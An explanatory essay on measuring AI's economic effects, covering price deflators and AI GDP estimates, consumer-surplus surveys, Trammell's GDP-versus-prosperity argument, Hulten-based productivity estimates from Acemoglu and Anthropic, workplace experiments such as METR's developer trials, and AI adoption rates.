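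IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options* covers a November discussion of this scenario between Furman, Paul Krugman and Jared Bernstein. It gives Furman's estimate as 0.6 to 0.7 points of growth, but in his own article the 0.6% is a difference in the level of GDP that built up over two years. Krugman suggested that Taiwan and Korea would feel most of the fall in equipment spending, since they make much of the hardware. Bernstein was more worried that opaque borrowing by AI companies could make a crash worse, a risk that a model based on past spending patterns may not capture.

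## Prices, quality and free services

Furman, the Federal Reserve economists and most others who estimate AI's contribution to growth rely on official price indexes to convert dollars into real output. For AI services, the choice of index can change the estimate by a factor of ten or more, because the price of a given level of ability has fallen so fast. Many people also use AI for free, so statisticians have no price to record.

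### How much depends on the deflator

Suppose customers spend $100 on AI answers one year and $242 the next, roughly the rate at which US spending on AI computing grew in 2025. Real output growth depends on how the price of an answer of the same quality changed.

| Fall in the price of a same-quality answer | Real output in year two (year one = 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 242 |
| 25% | 323 |
| Two-thirds | 726 |
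| 94%, to a sixteenth | 3,872 |

Statisticians try to measure price changes by comparing products of the same quality. This is easy when a shop sells the same product in both years, but new computers usually differ from last year's. One solution is hedonic adjustment, which treats a product as a bundle of characteristics and estimates what buyers pay for each. If buyers pay $5 for a gigabyte of memory, and this year's $1,000 laptop has 16 gigabytes more than last year's $1,000 laptop, then $80 of the price is for the extra memory, and the quality-adjusted price has fallen 8%.

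Timothy Taylor, who writes the blog Conversable Economist, notes that the consumer price index for computers and related goods fell by three-quarters between 2005 and 2018. Few shoppers paid three-quarters less, because most bought better machines. The index fell by about 10% a year on average. *Measuring the AI Economy*, by Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey, estimates that the price of AI answers falls by 94% a year. It notes that annual falls of 20 to 30% are unusually large even for semiconductors.

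### From electricity to real output

The quality of an AI answer cannot be measured in a unit like gigabytes, so Korinek and McKelvey use scores on ability tests to decide which models are of the same quality. They first estimate how much AI the country produces, starting from projections of data centres' electricity use because AI companies disclose little about their computing.

Chips of a given type draw a predictable amount of power. If a chip and its share of the cooling use one kilowatt, a data centre that consumes a million kilowatt-hours has used a million hours of chip time. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that computing is worth $2 million, even if the owner does not rent the chips out. Korinek and McKelvey make this calculation for the mix of chips in US data centres, using the lowest contract price they could find for each type.

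| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of AI computing | $36.9 billion | $90.5 billion | $219.2 billion |
| Physical computing, in Nvidia H100 chips | 1.1 million | 3.4 million | 10.7 million |

The $219 billion is therefore an estimate of what the computing would have cost to rent, and includes computing that nobody paid for separately. A second estimate, based on worldwide chip sales, shows spending growing faster, by 291% in 2024 and 166% in 2025, compared with about 145% and 142% in the US figures. Korinek and McKelvey regard the two estimates as consistent after allowing for the difference in coverage.

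Some of the computing is used for inference, which means producing answers for users, and the rest for research and training new models. Hardly any data exist on the proportions, so Korinek and McKelvey assume an even split.

Their price index for inference uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models. They sort the models into tiers by test score and track the monthly price of the cheapest model in each tier. A new top tier enters the index the month after it appears, so its arrival does not itself change the index. The price of a token at fixed ability fell about 97% a year, so a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens as a year earlier. But newer models' answers to benchmark questions became about 2.2 times as long each year, so a dollar bought only about 16 times as many answers (35 ÷ 2.2).

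Spending on inference rose 2.42 times in 2025. Multiplied by 16, that makes real inference output about 39 times as large as in 2024.

The factor of 39 can be split into three parts. Companies spent 2.4 times as much, and each dollar bought 1.3 times as much physical computing. Each unit of computing must then have produced about 12 times as many answers of the same quality, which is the largest and least certain of the three parts.

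To measure real training output, Korinek and McKelvey combine the physical quantity of computing with an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of given performance falls by about two-thirds a year. Real training output rose about ninefold. With equal weights for training and inference, total AI production rose 2,271%, to nearly 24 times its initial level.

### AI as an island

To get from production to GDP, Korinek and McKelvey imagine that all data centres and AI laboratories are on an island with its own national accounts. The island imports electricity and human labour and exports AI services. The models it trains stay there and count as investment. AI GDP is what the island produces minus what it imports.

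| Component in 2025 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Training and research computing | 109.6 |
| AI services | 164.4 |
| Electricity | −11.9 |
| Staff who build and run the services | −11.0 |
| Data centre staff | −0.4 |
| AI GDP | 250.7 |

The total is similar to the annual revenue of US passenger airlines. The table leaves out chips and buildings because the island imports them, so the imports offset the investment in its GDP. Like ordinary GDP, the total doesn't subtract depreciation as the chips wear out, so much of the $250.7 billion is the rental value of hardware built on the mainland.

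Korinek and McKelvey calculate the services figure by multiplying inference computing by 1.5, to allow for the AI companies' margin. They set the labour cost of those services at 10% of the same computing. If the original estimate of computing is too high, so is nearly every figure in the table.

The $164 billion is also much more than AI companies appear to have earned. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached a sales pace of $100 billion a year only in mid-2026. Part of the gap is deliberate, because Korinek and McKelvey want to count the computing behind free chatbots, which sales figures leave out. The electricity estimate presumably also includes AI that companies such as Google and Meta run inside their own products. Korinek and McKelvey call the figure revenue, but it is best read as the value of AI services produced.

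After adjusting for quality, they find that real AI GDP grew about 2,600% in 2024 and 2,658% in 2025. It grew slightly faster than AI production because the island's imports of electricity and labour grew much more slowly than its output.

### A $31 trillion AI economy

At those rates, real AI GDP rises from $42 billion in 2023 to $1.1 trillion in 2024 and $31.2 trillion in 2025, all in 2023 dollars. Taken literally, the 2025 figure would make the AI sector about as large as the whole US economy, which produces about $31 trillion a year according to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*.

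The figure comes from valuing 2025's output at 2023 prices, which nobody paid for that output. At 50 cents a print, the 5,000 photographs someone takes on a phone in a year would be worth $2,500, but at that price they might take only a hundred. Similarly, people use so many AI answers because the price has fallen.

The result also depends on the base year. With the same growth rates but 2025 as the base, AI GDP is $251 billion in 2025, $9 billion in 2024 and $0.3 billion in 2023.

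| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 2023 dollars | $42 billion | $1.1 trillion | $31.2 trillion |
| In 2025 dollars | $0.3 billion | $9 billion | $251 billion |
| In dollars of each year | $42 billion | $102 billion | $251 billion |

Only the bottom row is suitable for comparing AI with the rest of the economy in a given year. By that measure, AI was about 0.8% of US GDP in 2025. The growth rates, which are the same in the first two rows, can show how fast the quantity of AI output is rising.

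Korinek and McKelvey estimate that counting AI's quality improvements in full would have added at most 2 percentage points to US growth in 2024 and 4 points in 2025. When an industry grows 27-fold in a year, its calculated contribution to growth depends heavily on which year's share of GDP is used. AI GDP was about 0.35% of the economy in 2024, and at that weight it contributes about 9 points to growth in 2025. With 2025 prices as the weights, it contributes less than 1 point. A Fisher index, the type the BEA uses for GDP, takes the geometric mean of the two growth factors, which gives about 5 points. Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of at most 4 points is in the same range.

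Even 4 points is probably far too high, because it assumes that improvements in AI pass in full into final goods and services. Businesses buy much of the AI to produce their own products and services. If a law firm's AI becomes sixteen times better value, GDP gains the whole improvement only if the firm's clients get correspondingly better or cheaper legal work. But clients don't need sixteen times as many wills, and court hearings take as long as they did before.

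### Testing the assumptions

The weakest assumption is probably that test scores measure usefulness. Korinek and McKelvey concede that the link is uncertain, and add that people often use powerful models for simple tasks. Taylor makes a similar criticism on Conversable Economist, writing that hedonic adjustment accounts for changes in what producers make but does not directly measure how much buyers value them. Extra ability may be very valuable up to some point and worth little beyond it. Someone who uses a chatbot to correct spelling, for example, gains little from a model that can also prove theorems.

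The price index also follows the cheapest model in each tier, which many customers don't use. A company that stays with its existing supplier for reliability or security may see a much smaller fall in price.

The estimated growth of AI production depends less than one might expect on the assumed split of computing. Production would have grown about 33-fold in 2025 if inference took 80% of the computing, and about 15-fold if it took 20%.

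Profit margins could cause a larger error, because Korinek and McKelvey measure spending by the cost of computing but deflate it with the prices customers pay. Suppose a company spends $1 on computing to produce a million tokens and sells them for $2. A year later, $1 produces 10 million tokens, but competition has pushed the price down to $0.10 a million, so the company makes no profit. Because the price has fallen 20-fold, deflating by it would show output per dollar of computing rising 20-fold, when it rose only 10-fold. Korinek and McKelvey assume that margins have been roughly stable, partly because a separate study found them positive but modest.

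Carollo and colleagues cite an independent 2026 estimate that better algorithms make models about three times more efficient each year, whereas the inference calculation implies a factor of 12. The two figures may not measure the same thing, since companies can also cut prices by training small models to imitate large ones. But if each unit of computing had produced three times as many answers instead of 12, real inference output would have risen about ninefold in 2025 instead of 39-fold. That would still be extraordinary growth for any industry, so Korinek and McKelvey's broad finding would hold even if the details were wrong by a large margin.

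*Measuring the AI Economy Before GDP Can See It*, a published review, calls the project an important early step but treats the 2,000 to 2,600% growth rates as signals of productive capacity, not as ordinary GDP or welfare growth. It proposes that any AI satellite account include a range of estimates under different assumptions, which seems sensible because the results depend so much on the price index.

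Korinek and McKelvey make the capacity argument themselves, citing semiconductors, whose output soared for decades while falling prices kept their share of GDP small. They accept earlier research on the internet and computing, which found that errors in measuring such products were real but too small to explain weak productivity growth. They think AI could eventually be different because it might replace human labour, whereas better chips mostly helped people work. Buyers would then compare the price of AI with a worker's wage instead of the price of last year's model, and the price might stop falling so quickly. From that point, growth in AI capacity could raise GDP much more directly, and a government that had tracked only AI revenue would have little warning of the effect on its taxes.

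### Dearer hardware in 2026

While AI answers were getting cheaper, the equipment used to produce them became more expensive. According to Carollo and colleagues, memory chip prices surged in 2026 because of demand from data centres. Software prices also rose, perhaps partly because companies were adding AI features. Together, these increases raised headline inflation.

Answers can still get cheaper when chips get more expensive. If computing costs 30% more but a model needs only a third as much of it, the cost of an answer falls by 57%, a large drop but much smaller than 94%. Korinek and McKelvey expect rising computing prices and fast-growing business use to bring spending and real output closer together.

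The price rises also make investment harder to measure. If a company spends $100 million on servers in 2025 and $130 million on the same number of identical servers in 2026, its real investment has not changed. But if the official price index shows only a 10% increase, real investment appears to grow by 18%. Korinek and McKelvey's method instead holds the rental price of each type of chip constant, so it would miss the extra spending when rents rise.

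Software prices are even harder to measure because quality changes at the same time. Suppose a company adds an AI assistant to its $30 subscription and raises the price to $36. If customers value the assistant at $6, the quality-adjusted price is unchanged and real output per subscription has risen 20%. If they never use it, the whole increase is inflation. The BEA's revised figures for software prices, which helped raise the estimate of third-quarter growth in November, depend on judgements like these.

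### When a free tool replaces a paid service

Quality adjustment doesn't help when a service has no price to adjust. Suppose a family pays a translator $300 a year to translate letters from relatives abroad. It would have paid up to $350, so it gets $50 of consumer surplus, the value beyond what it pays. The family then switches to a free AI tool that does the job equally well. Ten neighbours, who never hired the translator because each would have paid at most $100, use the tool too.

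| | Paid translator | Free tool |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on translation, counted in GDP | $300 | $0 |
| Family's consumer surplus | $50 | $350 |
| Neighbours' consumer surplus | $0 | $1,000 |

GDP falls by $300, while users are $1,300 better off. The translator loses $300 of income, so the combined gain is $1,000, plus the value of whatever the translator does with the freed time. The fall in GDP may be temporary if the family spends its $300 elsewhere, but GDP still won't include the translation. If the customer were a company, translation would be an intermediate input, so GDP would not fall even at first.

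Messaging is a real example of the same effect. *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023) notes that when WhatsApp replaced paid text messages, GDP recorded the drop in phone companies' sales but not the benefit to people who could now message for free. Free services can also lower measured productivity. In the Adam Smith Institute's *We don’t believe the productivity numbers about AI*, Tim Worstall recalls asking Facebook how many people worked on free calls for Messenger and WhatsApp, and being told it was a couple of hundred engineers. The statistics count the engineers' hours but none of the calls, although the services now reach about four billion people. Worstall suspects that some of AI's output is missing in the same way, but he does not estimate how much.

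Advertising pays for many free services and appears in GDP, but it is a poor measure of their value. Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain that advertisers pay for the number of people who see an advert, regardless of how much those people value the page around it. A mediocre video with a million viewers can therefore earn more than an excellent medical guide with a thousand readers.

### Putting a value on free goods

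GDP-B, in which the B stands for benefits, is an attempt to add this missing value. Free services have no price, so researchers ask how much money people would accept to give them up. In a choice experiment, each person accepts or refuses an offer, such as $20 to go without Facebook for a month. The amount varies from person to person, and the share who refuse each amount gives a demand curve.

People may answer carelessly if their answers have no consequences, so some experiments make the choices real. In one method, a participant names the lowest payment they would accept to give up the good, and the researchers then draw an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as the named price, the participant receives the offered amount and gives up the good. The best strategy is to name the true amount, because a higher price risks missing an offer they would have liked and a lower one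 risks losing the good for less than it is worth to them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a lottery of this kind at a Dutch university laboratory to value smartphone cameras, and estimated that the improvement in smartphones adds about 0.63 percentage points a year to welfare growth. They valued Facebook using a representative sample of US internet users, and estimated that it added between 0.05 and 0.11 points a year from its launch in 2004 to 2017. The camera figure is less reliable for a whole country because it comes from a small and unusual group.

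Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, applied the approach to AI chatbots. Their surveys offered US users one of seven amounts, from $1 to $500, to give up all such tools for a month. They fitted a curve for the probability that a person accepts an offer of p dollars:

Pr(accept) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(α + β ln p))

The median valuation is the price at which the probability of refusal is one-half. The mean is the area under the refusal curve up to $500. Multiplying the mean by the number of users and by 12 months gives the annual consumer surplus.

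| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median valuation per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Mean valuation per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| US adult users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* reports a newer figure of $183 billion for July 2026. The figure has risen since March because more people used AI, even though the average valuation fell slightly. The fall does not necessarily mean that AI became less useful, because newer users may value it less than the early enthusiasts did.

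The median user would give up every chatbot for a month for about $11. The mean is much higher, at $124.50, partly because 12% of users refused even $500. The calculation caps those users' valuations at $500, so they alone account for about $60 of the mean. The total benefit is the number of users multiplied by the mean, so these users' benefits should count if they answered accurately. The blogger stevenc81 argues instead that the median is more trustworthy and would make the total only about $16 billion. The blogger has a better point about the half of respondents who use AI at work, because some of that benefit belongs to their employers and may already be in GDP through the firms' output.

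It is hard to know whether the enthusiasts answered accurately, because the chatbot survey was hypothetical. Unlike in the Facebook and camera experiments, nobody had to give anything up. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias but expect it to be similar in each survey, which would make the growth more reliable than the level. They also think the total could be too low, because of the $500 cap and because a year without AI might be more than twelve times as bad as a month without it.

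The $172 billion in consumer surplus should not be added to GDP, because GDP values goods at what people pay and leaves out the surplus they get from almost everything else they buy. Someone who pays $50 a month for water might need thousands of dollars to go without it. A fair comparison would also add the surplus from water, electricity and everything else. It is more useful to compare the $172 billion with sales. The paper uses a forecast of about $14.2 billion for worldwide consumer spending on generative AI in 2025, so users in the US alone seem to have received many times what AI companies earned from consumers everywhere.

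### Growth across possible futures

Better surveys could in principle correct GDP for new and free goods. The economist Philip Trammell of Epoch AI agrees, but thinks a deeper problem would remain. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) starts from the fact that statisticians calculate real growth by averaging the growth of all goods, weighted by each good's share of spending.

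This average is a reliable guide to how well off people are only if everyone has the same tastes and divides their budget in the same proportions whether they are rich or poor. These conditions don't hold in practice, since rich people spend a much smaller share of their income on food than poor people do.

Suppose an economy produces only food, and the quantity grows 5% a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows 1% a year. People are better off because they have as much food as before and music as well, but GDP growth falls. When music takes half of spending, growth is 3%, and when it takes 90%, growth is 1.4%. Music's share keeps rising because food becomes so plentiful that extra food is worth little, while performances remain scarce, so growth approaches 1%.

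If the musicians later disappear, people have the same food as if nobody had ever invented the quartet, but recorded GDP is lower. Real GDP therefore depends on the route an economy took as well as on what it now produces. A perfect GDP-B survey would count the quartet's value when it first appeared, but it would not remove this dependence.

Trammell accepts that people in countries with higher GDP generally live better, and that GDP and living standards have risen together over decades. But he argues that, when comparing possible futures at least 20 years away, people today should often hope for the one with slower GDP growth. AI could produce a great many new services that each grow slowly at first, so life might improve enormously while GDP growth stays below any threshold for AGI.

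He still considers explosive growth quite possible, but gives about even odds that growth never exceeds ten times its current rate. He sees a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as beaches or human company, permanently keeps growth below that rate. If nothing does, he sees a one-in-four chance that growth stays that low anyway, so the total probability is 1/3 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/2.

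Jeffrey Miron, quoted by the Cato Institute, defends real GDP per person as a good proxy for living standards because food, housing, health care and many other things people need have prices. GDP is also standardised, which makes countries easy to compare. In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) ask whether a poor measure is better than none. They want to infer living standards from how much people will pay to reduce their risk of death, reasoning that people who enjoy life more will pay more to keep it.

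Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, use GDP in the ordinary way. They ask readers to imagine how much richer people will be in 15 years and then convert the answer into a growth rate, so twice as rich means 4.7% a year. If Trammell is right, this conversion can fail, because people could become twice as well off without GDP doubling. Moll and Imas say, though, that GDP may miss some of AI's benefits, and their horizon of 10 to 15 years is shorter than his.

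The gap between GDP and prosperity depends on whether new goods grow more slowly than old ones. Many have grown faster, as semiconductors did. Trammell acknowledges this but thinks a wider range of goods could still slow growth, partly because researchers would have to divide their effort among more products. That argument would be weaker if companies could cheaply copy AI systems that do research, though these systems might also invent new products faster than they improve existing ones.

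## From faster tasks to national productivity

Most of the gain people expect from AI would come from doing ordinary work faster, such as writing a report in twenty minutes instead of an hour. Researchers can measure the time saved in experiments, one task at a time. The effect on national productivity also depends on how much of the economy consists of such tasks and on what people do with the time they save.

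### Hulten's theorem

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved the result behind most estimates of what AI could add to productivity. For tasks, it is:

TFP gain ≈ s₁c₁ + s₂c₂ + s₃c₃ + …

Here s is a task's share of GDP and c is the proportion by which its cost falls. TFP therefore rises by roughly the sum, over all tasks, of each task's share of GDP times its proportional cost saving. If report writing makes up 2% of GDP and AI makes it 30% cheaper, TFP rises by about 0.6%. The country had been using 2% of its labour and capital to write reports. It can now write the same reports with 30% less, and use the labour and capital it saves to produce something equally valuable.

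Hulten's original version covers industries and weights each one by its sales, because an industry can also save on the inputs it buys. If the miller in the bread economy made the same flour with 10% less of every input, including wheat, the saving would be $0.30, or 4.3% of the $7 GDP.

The theorem is an approximation that works well only for small savings. Some economists put the percentage fall in cost into the formula and others use the logarithm of the ratio of old cost to new cost, but the two versions give nearly the same result when savings are small. Suppose AI lowers the cost of tasks that account for 10% of all costs, and that σ, the elasticity of substitution in the bottleneck formula, is 0.5.

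| Fall in the tasks' cost | Gain using percentages | Gain using logarithms | Exact gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 80% | 8.0% | 17.5% | 12.0% |
| 99% | 9.9% | 58.5% | 20.8% |

If σ is between 0 and 1, the percentage version underestimates the gain from a large saving and the logarithmic version overestimates it.

The theorem also assumes that prices equal costs. If a software company charges $50 for something that costs $10 to make, then moving $10 of labour there from a competitive industry raises GDP by $40, on top of any cost saving. Moving labour the other way lowers GDP. AI will probably cause movements of both kinds, and the formula doesn't count them.

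The effect on GDP also depends on what happens to the freed workers. If the people who wrote reports end up unemployed, GDP does not rise, but TFP still does because the country produces the same output in fewer hours. The theorem is about making the same things more cheaply, so it leaves out new products and faster research.

### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used the percentage version. He started from a study implying that tasks exposed to AI account for about 20% of US work, measured by wages. Another study suggested that only 23% of exposed work would be worth automating within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of GDP. He estimated a 27% saving in labour costs by averaging two experiments, one on writing and one on customer support. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of these tasks, so their total cost falls by about 14.4%.

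4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

The TFP gain is for the whole decade and amounts to less than 0.07% a year. Companies would also invest more as productivity rose, which would bring the gain in output per hour to about 1.1%. Wells reports that Acemoglu reached a lower TFP figure for the decade, under 0.55%, by allowing for the fact that the experiments covered tasks that are relatively easy for AI to learn.

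The result is easy to change because it has only two inputs.

| Assumption | Share of GDP affected | Cost saving | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's estimate | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.7% |
| Firms use AI for all exposed tasks | 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| AI saves 80% of the labour | 4.6% | 43% | 2.0% |
| Both | 20% | 43% | 8.6% |

Both inputs now look low. The 23% came from research on computer vision, where a firm often has to buy cameras and pay for a custom system before it saves anything. A chatbot subscription costs far less. Workers were already using generative AI in 5.7% of their hours by mid-2025, according to survey figures in The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* (2026). Using AI during an hour of work doesn't necessarily make that work cheaper, but Acemoglu's 4.6% was meant to cover ten years. The savings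 estimate came from experiments with models that are now several generations old.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects instead that the formula leaves out the most important channels, especially research. It argues that even a moderate shift towards computing-heavy research methods could double productivity growth. That may be right over several decades, but is less likely to matter soon. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes research in its model and finds that this channel raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030, even in the most extreme scenario, because research still depends on physical tasks. The paper notes that its model omits some of the feedback between research and automation, so the figure is probably a lower bound.

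### Higher estimates from the same formula

Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains* applied Hulten's theorem to 100,000 conversations with its model Claude. Claude estimated from each conversation how long the task would have taken a professional without AI, and how long it took the person with AI. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and AI cut that by about 80%. The researchers matched the tasks to occupations in O*NET, weighted them by working time and wages, and assumed no gain on tasks that did not appear in the conversations. If the whole economy adopted AI over ten years and the models never improved, labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8% a year and TFP by an extra 1.1%.

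Acemoglu estimates a labour productivity gain of about 1.1% over ten years, and Anthropic's estimate is more than fifteen times as large. Anthropic's total implies that AI covers roughly 11% of work by wages, a little over twice Acemoglu's 4.6%. Anthropic's time saving per task is three times as large, 80% against 27%, and the logarithmic version of the formula doubles the effect of the 80% saving. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how much time AI saves on each task and how to convert a large saving into a productivity gain.

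Anthropic sells Claude, and its estimate of an 80% time saving is hard to check. The researchers tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts, although the developers knew the code and Claude had only a title and description. This tests only the estimates of how long tasks take without Claude. The estimates of time spent with Claude leave out any time people spend correcting its work after they close the chat. People also bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well, while the calculation applies the saving to every instance of the task in the economy.

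In January, Anthropic (2026) revised the estimate using a million conversations and a million records from businesses that connect Claude to their own software. It multiplied each task's time saving by how often Claude succeeded at the task. It then set σ at 0.5 within each occupation to allow for bottlenecks, since a teacher who plans lessons faster still spends as long in the classroom.

| Extra labour productivity growth, points a year | Claude chat | Business software |
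|---|---|---|
| Original method | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| After failed tasks | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| After failed tasks and bottlenecks | 0.8 | 0.6 |

When σ is 1.5 and workers can shift towards the tasks AI speeds up most, the original estimate of 1.8 rises to between 2.2 and 2.6. The value of σ therefore affects the estimate about as much as the failure rate does.

Multiplying the time AI saves by its success rate probably still overstates the savings. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand and 12 minutes with AI, and AI succeeds two times out of three. Multiplying the 48 minutes saved by two-thirds gives 32 minutes. But each failure wastes 12 minutes before the person does the task by hand, so the average saving is only 28 minutes, minus the time it takes to notice failures.

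However, the data are from November 2025, and Anthropic has released several stronger models since. In that data, Claude succeeded on about 60% of businesses' tasks that would take a person under an hour and about 45% of those that would take five hours or more. Better models should reduce the adjustment for failure, but they would help much less with the classroom.

Forecasts by banks and consultants in 2023 mostly assumed that AI would affect far more work than Acemoglu did. Goldman Sachs, for example, thought that it could take over about a quarter of current work and add about 1.5 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth. Korinek and colleagues put several such forecasts into one model with σ at 0.5 and described three scenarios for 2030. GDP is 1.6% higher than without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3% higher in the substantial one and 32% higher in the extreme one, in which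 AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. They don't assign probabilities to the scenarios. They also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected of AI, and the median answers were close to the substantial scenario.

They list the Penn Wharton Budget Model's projection as comparable with the 8.3%. But Wells puts that projection at a gain of 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075, which seems much closer to the modest scenario. Almost all of the difference between the three scenarios appears after 2027, so data from 2026 can hardly distinguish them.

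### Experiments on single tasks

The first large study of generative AI at work covered about 5,000 customer support agents at a software company, which introduced an AI assistant gradually. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond compared agents before and after they got it. With the assistant, agents resolved 14% more problems per hour on average. New agents improved by about a third, while the most experienced hardly improved.

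Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang ran a randomised online experiment on writing tasks with 453 college-educated professionals. Wells reports that the half with ChatGPT took 40% less time and produced work of 18% higher quality. Two weeks later, they were twice as likely as the control group to be using ChatGPT in their real jobs. A 40% cut in time means 67% more output per hour, much larger than the 14% gain in output per hour in customer support.

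In the best-known consulting study, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave GPT-4 to some of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks suited to the model, consultants with GPT-4 completed about 12% more work and finished about 25% faster than those without it. On a task the researchers chose because the model would get it wrong, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. All three studies used models from 2023 or earlier, so their averages are now mainly of historical interest.

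Software development has had more trials than any other occupation. In an early one, programmers with GitHub's Copilot wrote a small web server 56% faster than those without it. Later, Microsoft, Accenture and a third company randomly gave some of nearly 5,000 developers access to Copilot, and those with access completed 26% more tasks. The later result is more convincing because it comes from developers' normal work rather than an exercise set by researchers, although the number of completed tasks can also rise if developers split their work into smaller pieces.

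METR's trial in early 2025 had the opposite result. It recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for years and paid them $150 an hour. They listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. With AI, they took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer, but they thought AI had made them about 20% faster. This misjudgment is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them, even though newer models have since replaced those in the trial.

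In August 2025 METR began a second trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so either result could be due to chance.

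METR thinks the true gain was larger, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part, though the lower pay of $50 an hour may also have put them off. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to risk doing without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours unaided, and AI cuts three of them to 1 hour and the rest to 9 hours. AI saves 34 of the 100 hours. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, METR measures a saving of only 7 hours out of 70, or 10%.

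Developers also began to run several AI agents at once, so the time they spent on any one task became hard to define. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial is no longer reliable. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, fixed tasks, or a design in which each developer uses AI for everything or nothing. The all-or-nothing design would stop developers from withholding individual tasks but would make it harder to recruit developers who depend on AI.

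METR has also tried cheaper methods. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used an AI judge to estimate how long the work in 5,305 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would have taken by hand. The sessions came from seven members of METR's technical staff, and the estimated speedups ranged from 1.5 to 13 times. The paper treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the true gain.

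Time savings can overstate the gains from AI, partly because people use it for things they would not otherwise have done. Epoch AI makes this point about code that would not have been worth writing by hand. Suppose a programmer spends an hour getting an agent to build a chart that would have taken ten hours by hand, but was worth only two hours of work to them. The time saving appears to be nine hours, but the gain is worth one hour of work.

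Self-reported gains have also grown quickly. Respondents to METR's *AI usage survey* (2026) estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew the results of the 2025 trial.

### How many firms and workers use AI

The results of a task experiment apply to people who use AI. To estimate the total effect on national productivity, economists also need adoption rates, and published rates differ widely.

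| Measure | Date | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI in any business function (Census Bureau) | Late 2025 | 17% |
| US businesses paying for AI tools (Ramp) | August 2026 | 56.1% |
| Executives who say their firm uses AI, four countries | Winter 2025–26 | 69% |
| The same survey, US only | Winter 2025–26 | 78% |
| US workers using generative AI at work | November 2025 | 41% |
| US work hours involving generative AI | Mid-2025 | 5.7% |

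The Census Bureau counts a two-person shop and a bank as one firm each, and most firms are small. Ramp, a payments company, tracks card and invoice spending by its own customers, who are probably keener on new technology than most firms. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that Ramp's AI adoption rate rose only 0.4 points in August. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, told Fortune that apart from coding agents, AI companies had not yet built a product that meaningfully raised productivity for most white-collar workers.

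The last row, the share of hours, is the most useful for Hulten's formula, because adoption rates count a firm even if only one employee uses a chatbot once a week. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who run the survey behind the last two rows, found that this share rose from 4.1% in late 2024. The Economist's estimate of AI's recent effect appears to multiply the increase of 1.6 points by 15% to 30%, the average gain found in a review of workplace studies. This gives 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points of productivity growth over a year, which The Economist considers almost certainly too high because it assumes that people use all the saved time productively.

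Bick, Blandin and Deming have also asked workers directly how much time generative AI saves them. In November 2024, users reported saving about 5.4% of their work hours, equivalent to 1.4% of hours across all workers, including non-users.

### From the worker to the firm

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that AI could plausibly change, such as accounting, teaching and programming, and linked the answers to government data on pay and hours. AI users reported saving about 3% of their time. By the end of 2024, however, neither their pay nor their recorded hours had changed noticeably compared with other workers', and the data ruled out an effect of more than 1 or 2%. Humlum and Vestergaard estimate that only 3% to 7% of the gain reached workers' pay. The rest could have gone to employers or customers, or have produced nothing, and pay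 records cannot distinguish these cases.

Between November 2025 and January 2026, Ivan Yotzov of the Bank of England and colleagues asked nearly 6,000 senior managers in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia the same questions about AI. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports that 89% saw no effect on labour productivity over the past three years and that the average gain was 0.29%. That is about a fifth of the 1.4% of hours that American workers said they had saved with AI by late 2024. The managers expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce jobs by 0.7% over the next three years.

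The 89% may partly reflect how hard it is to notice a small gain. A finance chief whose company's sales vary by 5% each year would struggle to notice that AI had added 1%. The same managers used AI for only about 1.5 hours a week themselves. The survey also ended just as coding agents were spreading, so its results are somewhat dated.

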